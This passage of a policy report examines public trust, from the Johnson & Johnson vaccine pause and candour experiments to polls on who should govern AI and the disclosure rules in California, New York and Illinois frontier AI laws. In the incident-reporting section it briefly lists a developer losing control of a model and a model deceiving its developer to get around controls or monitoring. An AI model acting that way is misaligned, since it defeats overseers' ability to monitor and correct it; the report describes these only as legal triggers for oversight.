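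The pause sharply reduced demand for that vaccine. Among women aged 18 to 48 who were open to vaccination, the share willing to take it fell from 46% in the week before the pause to 17% in the week after, according to SurveyMonkey polling. Willingness also fell among men and older people, who were at less risk of the clots.

Vaccination in general suffered much less. The COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* found that nearly everyone had heard of the pause but that hesitancy did not increase. The researchers also questioned 1,143 unvaccinated people again after first surveying them before the pause. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021) reports that these people's intentions were stable, with a slight shift towards vaccination. This is better evidence than most polls offer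 because it compares the same people before and after.

Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, surveyed about 89,000 American adults online between March and May 2021. Among the unvaccinated, the hesitant share rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. Some of the rise was inevitable, because willing people were getting vaccinated and leaving the group.

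The researchers also described the pause to respondents and asked how it affected them. The answers depended heavily on whether people already trusted the CDC:

| Reaction to the pause | Trusted the CDC | Did not trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| **More willing to have a different COVID-19 vaccine** | 44% | 13% |
| **Less willing to have a different COVID-19 vaccine** | 22% | 64% |
| **More trust in vaccine safety monitoring** | 47% | 19% |
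| **Less trust in vaccine safety monitoring** | 13% | 52% |

People who trusted the agency tended to see the pause as proof that the system worked, while people who distrusted the agency tended to see it as proof that the vaccines were dangerous. British readers had also interpreted news about GM food in line with their existing views. The same admission can therefore help a trusted agency and hurt a distrusted one, at least at first.

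These figures probably exaggerate how many people changed their minds. Someone who never intended to get vaccinated can easily say that the latest news has made her less willing. In *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, Mishra and Dexter (2024) designed their questions to reduce this problem. Of 557 unvaccinated people, nearly half said the pause had lowered their confidence in the safety of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but about three-quarters reported no change in their intention to get one of the other vaccines.

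Mishra and Dexter asked people who had read the CDC's web page, which mentioned "a small number of reports" of clots, how many reports they thought that meant. In a group chosen for their doubts about the vaccines, 69% guessed 100 or more, as did 47% of a more general group. There were six, and the CDC could have reduced alarm just by saying so.

In March 2021, many European governments briefly stopped using the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine because of similar clots. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared 19 countries that paused with nine that did not. In the following weeks, the share of adults with a first dose of any vaccine was about half a percentage point lower in the countries that paused than their earlier trends predicted. The difference was far too small to distinguish from chance.

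The study covered only 28 countries, so it could have missed a modest effect. People in countries that kept using the vaccine had also heard about the clots. Jain and Lorgelly left out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed using the vaccine. More importantly, Americans and Europeans could usually get a different COVID-19 vaccine. In a country with only one vaccine, losing demand for it would end the whole programme.

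### Open bad news or vague reassurance?

A pause combines an admission of risk with an interruption in supply, so it is a poor test of candour alone. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on candour with more than 13,000 people, about half Danes and half Americans. Some participants read vague, reassuring statements about a vaccine. Others read clear facts about it, which were neutral or favourable in some versions and unfavourable in others.

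Clear bad news made people less willing to have the vaccine, so officials who fear candour are right about its immediate effect. But candour also increased trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Michael Bang Petersen, who led the research, argues in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that hesitation caused by real facts is easier to deal with than suspicion, because officials can explain why the vaccine is still worth having.

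He also says that openness "ensures long-term trust". The experiments do not show this, because they measured trust just after people read a message. To test the claim, researchers would have to follow people until a problem emerged.

Two British-led experiments imitated this by giving people bad news in a second stage. In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Half read that it was 60% effective. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Both groups trusted the speaker equally and were equally willing to have the vaccine. Everyone then read that better research put the figure nearer 40%. Trust and willingness fell in both groups, but further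 among people who had first read the 60% figure, by about a third of a standard deviation.

Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a larger experiment of this kind a month later, with 2,165 people. Giving a range for a vaccine's safety and effectiveness did not noticeably reduce people's confidence in it at first. When the results turned out worse than expected but still within the range, people who had seen the range kept more of their confidence than those who had not.

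Admitting uncertainty therefore seems less likely to deter people than admitting a specific harm. A range of 50% to 70% leaves most people's decision unchanged, while news of a dangerous side effect gives them a reason to refuse. Still, a balanced account of harms need not reduce trust. The Communication Initiative describes a trial with 2,928 British adults that compared a persuasive message adapted from the National Health Service with messages that set out benefits, risks and gaps in the evidence. Readers overall found the balanced messages no less trustworthy, and Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health notes that people with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found them slightly more trustworthy.

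Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, recalls a 1995 study by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic in which admitting uncertainty made an agency seem more honest but less competent. In *"Good guys" are more likely to cut ethical corners of trust* (2011), Sandman welcomes both effects, because people who expect officials to work miracles will later feel betrayed. He also warns that public health agencies are especially tempted to exaggerate, since they have a good cause and people tend to believe them.

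The case for admitting a risk is strongest when the truth is likely to come out, because the experiments suggest that a confident claim then damages trust more than a cautious one. The case is weaker when nobody would otherwise discover the risk, and the main argument is then that people are entitled to know what they are agreeing to. In both stages of these experiments, participants reacted to invented announcements within a few minutes. No study described here followed real patients for years to see whether an honest warning about one vaccine made them more willing to accept the next.

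### Compensation without proving fault

Some people will not believe an agency no matter how openly it speaks. Sandman advises organisations to make themselves accountable as well as trustworthy, and no-fault compensation for vaccine injuries is one way to do so. Under such a scheme, a government that says serious injuries are very rare also promises to compensate anyone who suffers one, without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

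The American scheme grew out of lawsuits in the early 1980s, when parents sued the makers of a whooping cough vaccine that they believed had damaged their children's brains. Scientists disagreed about whether it had, and several companies stopped making vaccines because of the lawsuits. Parents' groups and paediatricians both wanted a solution, and Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in 1986.

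The injured person files a claim against the government in a special court. Compensation comes from a tax on each vaccine dose of 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. An official table lists recognised injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear. If a claim matches the table, the court presumes the vaccine was responsible unless the government shows another cause. If it doesn't match, the claimant must provide evidence that the vaccine caused the injury. The government settles many of these claims without accepting that the vaccine was the cause, so a family can receive compensation while scientists still disagree.

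The value of a promise to compensate people depends on the scheme that pays them. The maximum payment for pain and suffering is still $250,000, the figure Congress set in 1986, and claims can take years. COVID-19 vaccines come under a separate emergency programme with a one-year filing deadline, no hearing before a judge and no payment for pain and suffering. By 2025 people had filed more than 10,000 claims over these vaccines, and the programme had paid only a few dozen. Someone injured by the Johnson & Johnson vaccine might reasonably conclude that the government had been open about the risk but less generous to the people who were harmed.

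Critics, including the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., say that even the main scheme protects manufacturers and treats claimants as opponents. Supporters reply that without it, companies might again stop making vaccines. Neither argument shows whether compensation increases trust, which researchers have studied much less than the effects of messages. An offer of compensation could even make a vaccine seem more dangerous, as the offer of money may have done for the nuclear waste repository in Wolfenschiessen.

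### Rival sources of vaccine advice in the United States

Kennedy, a long-standing critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. That June he dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the outside experts who advise the CDC on which vaccines people should have. The committee's votes also help determine which vaccines insurers must cover. He said that conflicts of interest had made the committee a rubber stamp for new vaccines, and that only replacing every member would restore public confidence. His opponents replied that members already had to declare conflicts of interest and abstain from votes affected by them, and that several of his replacements were known for opposing vaccines.

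In January 2026 the CDC cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating every child. Officials said this would bring the US schedule closer to those of countries such as Denmark and help rebuild trust. The American Academy of Pediatrics said there was no new evidence to justify the change and kept its own, longer schedule. In March a federal judge blocked the new schedule and most of Kennedy's appointments to the committee while a lawsuit by the academy continued.

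Some states had already stopped relying on the CDC. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint vaccine advice, saying that politics had taken over the agency. A group of north-eastern states made similar arrangements. Kennedy's department replied that Democratic-run states had destroyed trust in public health with school closures and vaccine requirements during the pandemic.

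In November 2025 the CDC also changed its web page on vaccines and autism. For years the page had said there was no link, as a large body of research indicates. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC*, the new text said this claim was not evidence-based because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It also said health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. Debra Houry, the agency's former chief medical officer, said in CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* that CDC scientists had played no part in the change. Children's Health Defense, the anti-vaccine group Kennedy founded, celebrated it.

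The new page misleads readers about how likely a link between vaccines and autism is, even though it might look like the kind of candour that the experiments favour. It stresses that studies have not ruled out a link, which no study can completely do, without giving the weight of the evidence from decades of research. Stewart's group had also said that it could not rule out harm, but it had little research to go on and put the balance of evidence first.

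In *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*, Böhm and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the change on 2,989 American adults. Some read the old text, some the new text and some neither. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, people who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to have them and trusted the CDC less, whatever their politics. The new text both stressed doubt and accused health authorities of ignoring evidence, so the experiment cannot show which did more damage. Highlighting uncertainty where scientists broadly agree can create doubt out of proportion to the evidence, a co-author says in the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026). The researchers do not oppose openness about real uncertainty.

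Surveys suggest that many Americans now give more weight to doctors' organisations than to the federal government on vaccines. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that people were more likely to accept the American Medical Association's guidance on vaccine safety than the CDC's. In September 2025, the health research group KFF found that half of adults trusted the CDC at least a fair amount for reliable vaccine information, down from 63% two years earlier, while about two-thirds trusted the doctors' organisations.

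Few people are certain that the scientists are wrong. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty* (2025) reports that 63% of adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, but fewer than 5% thought it was definitely true. Most were unsure, which leaves them more open to persuasion by whichever source they decide to trust.

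## Whom the public trusts to govern frontier AI

Americans who doubt the CDC can turn to doctors' organisations, and they can judge both by their records. People have much less evidence for judging who should govern frontier AI. Neither the United States nor Britain has a national regulator for it, so pollsters have to ask about political parties, companies and hypothetical bodies. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier surveys by the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that people generally support regulating AI but often have only low to middling trust in technology companies or governments to do it well.

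### Parties, companies and governments

AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with AI. Still, about eight in ten thought the government should make keeping AI under human control a priority.

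People have little trust in the leaders of AI companies either. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 45% of Americans had no trust in them at all, 29% answered "not so much" and 3% had a lot of trust. These figures do not show whether people trust politicians more or less than company leaders, because the two pollsters asked different questions.

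In October 2026, University of Southern California researchers asked 2,980 Americans how much they trusted big technology companies and the national government to do what was best for society in developing data centres. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, report that 71% did not trust the companies at all and 59% did not trust the government at all. In the same survey, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. But data centres also cause local disputes over electricity and land, so people might rank the two differently if asked about the AI models themselves.

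In Britain, distrust of the government is more common than distrust of large technology companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that argues for stronger AI regulation, surveyed 1,928 adults in late 2025. It found that 59% did not trust the government and 51% did not trust large technology companies, according to a repost of its press release, *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025). Parker (2025), in *Great (public) expectations*, adds that 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. Better technical expertise alone would not remove this concern, because it is about the government's intentions.

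### What people want instead

In October 2026 Navigator Research, a progressive American polling project, asked people whom they most trusted to regulate AI and let them choose up to three answers. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they answered as follows:

| Whom people most trusted to regulate AI | Share choosing it |
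|---|---|
| **Independent experts outside government and the AI industry** | 48% |
| **A new federal agency, similar to the Food and Drug Administration** | 33% |
| **AI companies** | 21% |
| **An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations** | 21% |
| **None of those listed** | 17% |

The experts had a clear lead, but slightly more than half of people did not pick them, even with three choices. The two-thirds who did not pick a new agency may have preferred other options without distrusting it.

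Independent oversight is popular in other polls too. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% would not. This is stronger evidence than a poll that only asks whether safety matters, because respondents had to weigh safety against slower development. But the pollsters did not tell them who would write the standards, or that Chinese companies might get ahead while American ones waited. The wording may also have raised support, since few people object to anything described as both "independent" and "safe".

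An Australian campaign survey shows how much a poll's results can depend on the answers it offers. In Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report* (2026), the most popular option was a balanced approach that would keep people safe and still allow innovation. When the pollsters removed that option and left only minimal rules or strict rules, 69% chose strict rules. A campaigner could cite the 69% as evidence that Australians want strict regulation, and an industry group could cite the support for a balanced approach as evidence that they do not.

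The most detailed British figures come from a survey of 3,513 people by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. NatCen's *How does public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that the fieldwork took place in November 2024 and used a panel recruited by random sampling, which is usually more reliable than a panel of volunteers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) reports that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators, and not just companies, to have the power to stop a product that could seriously harm the public. Half of respondents did not feel that decisions about AI represented their views and values, while 27% felt they did.

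When asked who should be most responsible for making sure people use AI safely, 58% of respondents chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies developing it. Respondents could evidently choose both. Those under 45 leaned towards the companies and those over 55 towards a regulator. But holding a company responsible is different from trusting it. Most people would hold a carmaker responsible for its brakes and still want someone else to test them.

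### An experiment in seven countries

People who answer poll questions one at a time can favour safety, innovation, national control and international cooperation all at once. To make people choose between them, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. They used a conjoint design, which shows respondents pairs of packages whose features vary at random.

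Each package was a hypothetical proposal for regulating AI, meant either to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. A respondent might, for example, choose between national safety rules developed by firms and international innovation rules developed by governments. Each respondent judged nine pairs of packages, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

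People chose the proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those aimed at innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points. A computer set the proposals' features at random, so the two groups were on average the same in other ways, and the difference in purpose must have been the reason for the gap. The preference for government over firms was only about a quarter as large, and so was the preference for international over national rules.

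Even this small preference for government may be overstated. It was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third sets of questions than in the first, so people's initial answers showed hardly any preference. It also disappeared when the subject was AI in the workplace.

The results varied by country. The second column of this table gives average agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7:

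| Country | Support for regulation | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brazil** | 5.28 | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| **China** | 5.59 | No clear preference | Government | National |
| **Germany** | 5.30 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| **India** | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
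| **South Africa** | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| **United Kingdom** | 5.54 | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| **United States** | 5.40 | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Brazilians and South Africans may be more open to company rules because their states are less well equipped to govern a complex technology. That would reflect a lack of confidence in the government's ability more than a lack of trust in it. The preference for government was strongest in China, where some people may be wary of criticising the authorities in a survey.

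The respondents came from online panels, and about 39% failed an attention check. The results barely changed when Lundgren and Tallberg excluded these respondents, which suggests that careless answers did not create the preferences.

Surprisingly, trust in government did not predict whether people wanted AI regulated. After allowing for differences such as country, age and education, people with high trust in their government scored only about 0.12 points higher on the seven-point scale than people with low trust, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But people with more trust in their government more strongly preferred government-led rules over rules made by firms.

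Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned either analysis, so both results are tentative. They also asked how much "confidence" people had in their government in general, which people might rate low because of taxes or a scandal.

Trust may matter more for whether people welcome AI. *What the UK thinks about AI*, a report by the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster, draws on a 2025 survey of 3,727 British adults. Commenting on the report in the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action*, the political scientist Helen Margetts said that enthusiasm for AI was strongly related to trust in public institutions to regulate it. This is only a correlation, and people who already like AI may be more inclined to trust those institutions.

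### Wanting rules from a government one distrusts

People who distrust their government may still want it to regulate AI, partly because AI frightens them more than the government does. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who saw AI mainly as a risk scored about 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, roughly five times the difference associated with trust in government. They also had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. Fear of AI fits these results better than trust in government does, though the results don't prove that fear causes the demand for rules.

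People may also support regulation because they see the government as the lesser evil. In the University of Southern California survey, more Americans completely distrusted the technology companies than the government, and distrust of the companies was a key predictor of wanting regulation. In Britain, however, more people distrusted the government than large technology companies, yet the public still overwhelmingly wanted regulation. The lesser-evil explanation may therefore hold for many Americans, but it cannot fully explain support for regulation.

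Another possible explanation is that people distinguish between the politicians in charge and the rules or bodies that might restrain them. Parker reports that 89% of the British respondents in late 2025 thought it important that AI regulation be independent. Someone who suspects ministers of favouring technology companies has a sensible reason to want an independent regulator. In the United States, independent experts polled ahead of a federal agency in Navigator's survey, which also fits this explanation.

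Written rules can also reduce how much people need to trust institutions. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% of British respondents said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. In the full survey, 65% said they would be more comfortable if they could appeal against an AI decision. A right of appeal gives people some protection even if they trust neither the company nor the minister. But the government still has to enforce the law, which may disappoint people who distrust it.

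Distrust of officials could also lead people to opposite views of AI. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed answers from 40,960 people in 24 country samples of the World Values Survey. They write that someone might think well of AI because they are confident that legitimate institutions can govern it responsibly, or because they distrust human officials or experts and see a machine as a fairer alternative. Their data cannot show how many people reason in either way. But if distrust makes some people want strict rules and others eager to let AI replace officials, the two reactions could cancel out in an average, which might help explain why Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear link.

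Some of the support for regulation probably exists because people can agree with a pollster without giving anything up. In the conjoint experiment, people on average rated even the less popular kinds of proposal above the midpoint of the scale. This support might shrink if people had to accept higher prices or wait longer for a useful product. However, large majorities still choose safety when pollsters say that it would slow AI down, so easy approval cannot account for all of the support.

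### Would people trust the experts once they had names?

The "independent experts" in Navigator's poll had no names, employers or record, so respondents could imagine experts who shared their views, which they could not do with a real committee. Real bodies may also be almost unknown, as the Minderoo Foundation found that only 9% of Australians had heard of their country's AI Safety Institute.

Someone would have to appoint and pay the experts, and many of the people who know most about frontier AI work for the companies that build it. Excluding them might leave the panel short of expertise, but including them would draw the same complaint about conflicts of interest that Kennedy made about the vaccine committee. The experts might then delay a model that millions of people wanted to use, or approve one that later helped someone commit a serious crime. Either decision would give people a reason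 to distrust the experts that respondents didn't have when they answered Navigator's question.

Other regulators' experience suggests that a frontier AI regulator could either keep or lose the public's trust. Britain's Food Standards Agency has kept the trust of most people who know it, while trust in the CDC has fallen. Both had experts, so expertise alone was not enough to keep public trust.

It is also unclear how much of this research applies to frontier AI. The British survey covered uses such as detecting cancer, assessing welfare claims and recognising faces. Someone who wants more regulation of "AI" may be thinking of fake videos or her job, and have no view on whether a company should release its most capable model. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that artificial general intelligence (AI that could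 match people across most kinds of thinking) was almost absent. Researchers also used "trust" to mean several things, from a machine's reliability to faith in the institution using it.

Strong majorities for regulation do not show how much people care about it. Navigator Research found that 21% of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on in October 2026, up from 7% in December 2025. In the October survey, 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. A politician could ignore the demand for regulation and lose few votes, at least until something goes badly wrong.

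Researchers could learn more about trust in experts by naming a real body, describing an unpopular decision it might make, and asking people on both sides whether they would still trust that body. Better still, they could question the same people before and after a real decision, as American researchers did when health agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine.

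## Rules for frontier AI that do not rely on taking developers' word

A panel of independent experts could judge frontier AI only if it had facts that the developers hold, such as how a model behaved in testing and what has gone wrong inside the company. Three American states have passed laws requiring developers to disclose some of these facts. California's took effect in January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages from the same day.

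### The report behind California's law

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. He then asked three people to advise him on what to do instead: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. With 20 other contributors, they published a draft in March 2025 and, after taking comments, a final version that June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out principles for writing a bill but does not back any particular one.

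Three older technologies served as the main examples: tobacco, oil and the internet. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while telling the public that the science was uncertain. Oil companies did much the same with climate change, which their scientists had forecast quite accurately. In both cases, outsiders could not see or check what the companies knew. The internet's designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, infected 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day, and the weaknesses it exploited were hard to remove later. The briefer examples of pesticides, building codes and seat belts covered industries that did well under detailed safety rules.

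Bommasani and colleagues use "trust but verify" to mean that governments should use developers' expertise but make sure someone independent can check their claims. In the terms of the 1993 American task force on radioactive waste, this depends much less on trust in developers' intentions than on confidence in their competence. The report recommends public disclosure, outside testing, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It also suggests a legal "safe harbor" for independent researchers, because developers' terms of service often forbade the tests needed to find safety flaws.

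The comparison with tobacco is useful, but it understates how much outside testing matters for AI. Tobacco companies hid what they knew, whereas an AI developer may not know what a new model can do. Bommasani and colleagues accept that developers alone cannot fully understand the technology. A disclosure rule covers only what a company has already found out.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law three months after the report. A California Legislature analysis described the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations with "a very light-touch approach". The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) said the law would help build public trust. But the law requires much more disclosure than verification. Earlier Californian proposals would have required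 outside audits, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. The final law only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, and it gives researchers no safe harbor.

### What the three states require

New York and Illinois followed with similar laws, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

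| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published safety framework** | From 2026 | From 2027 | From 2028 |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Who receives the report** | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| **New whistleblower protection** | Yes | No | Yes |
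| **Annual independent audit** | No | No | From 2028 |
| **Maximum penalty for each violation** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three laws effectively set a national standard, because developers will offer their models in these states as well as elsewhere.

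### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. In it, large developers must explain how they decide whether a model is dangerous, how they reduce the danger, how they guard the model against theft, and how they manage models used only inside the company. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

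The leading developers had already published frameworks voluntarily. The laws add a penalty for a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about it. A company can defend a wrong statement by showing it was reasonable and made in good faith.

The developer still decides what to promise, and it can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company about to miss its own safety standard could therefore lower the standard, though outsiders would see that it had done so. New York's wording is slightly tougher because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The state's new office can also write further rules.

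The penalties are small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York's original bill allowed $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor negotiated changes to the bill and signed the amended version in March 2026. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these fines, and none of the laws provides for government inspections of the companies to find violations.

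### Incident reports

The deadlines of 15 days and 72 hours apply only to a "critical safety incident". The three laws define it in the same way, as any of these events:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
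- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

The term "catastrophic risk" covers only a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A model could break into a hospital's computers and cost the hospital $10 million without triggering a report, if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer.

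California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so a company cannot delay its report by investigating slowly. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

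The reports are confidential, and each state will publish only an anonymised annual summary. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's follows in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Large developers must also send the state regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

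Some secrecy is reasonable because a report might describe a flaw that other people could exploit, and companies may be franker in private. American aviation has long relied on confidential reports of safety problems. But if the public cannot find out whether a company reported a particular incident, the reports give people little reason to trust that company.

### Whistleblowers

Japan's nuclear regulator learned of the false earthquake data at Hamaoka only because someone told it. California and Illinois have tried to make it safer for AI developers' employees to give such warnings. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, but the new protection does not cover talking to journalists.

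Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous complaints and give each complainant monthly updates on what they have done in response. In California, an employee who sues over retaliation must show that reporting the problem contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a problem would have to rely on older, more general laws. Bommasani and colleagues had discussed whether to protect contractors too, noting that this would cost more but make developers more accountable.

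### Illinois's independent audits

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the state's rules on frameworks and transparency reports. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in the United States.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor's report must explain any important departures from the rules, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest. The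 developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

This is the closest any of the three states comes to "verify", but the audit has limits. The auditor checks whether the developer kept its promises, and a developer with a weak framework could keep all of them. The required audit does not cover the law's incident-reporting rules, which are in a different section, although the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the Act does not define "internal controls", so auditors will have to work out what to look for. Developers also choose what to redact, subject to a list of permitted reasons, and send the state the redacted version.

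### Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives officials more power to check developers' claims. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

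Under the Act, the Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to test it, and ultimately order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to comply. Signatories agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused. The code calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases, but developers still write their own frameworks.

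Britain has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models, often before release. Its staff have technical skills that few regulators can match, and they do not work for the developers. But developers give the institute early access voluntarily, and it cannot block a model or order a company to fix one. A developer that disliked the results could refuse access next time. The institute does not certify models as safe, so a developer cannot fairly present its tests as an endorsement.

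### Three federal proposals

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026. The AI policy publication Transformer describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

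| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| **SAFE AI Act** (discussion draft) | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and developers would be liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions |

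Evaluators inside the companies would reduce reliance on developers' own accounts more than any of the state laws does. They could see test results as they came in and talk to the engineers, as safety inspectors do in Boeing's factories. The draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. All three proposals would also put the regulator in a department that also promotes American business. Britain abandoned this kind of arrangement for food, as Japan did for nuclear power.

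Until Congress acts, the state laws are vulnerable to federal opposition. IAPP describes a White House executive order meant to limit them through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

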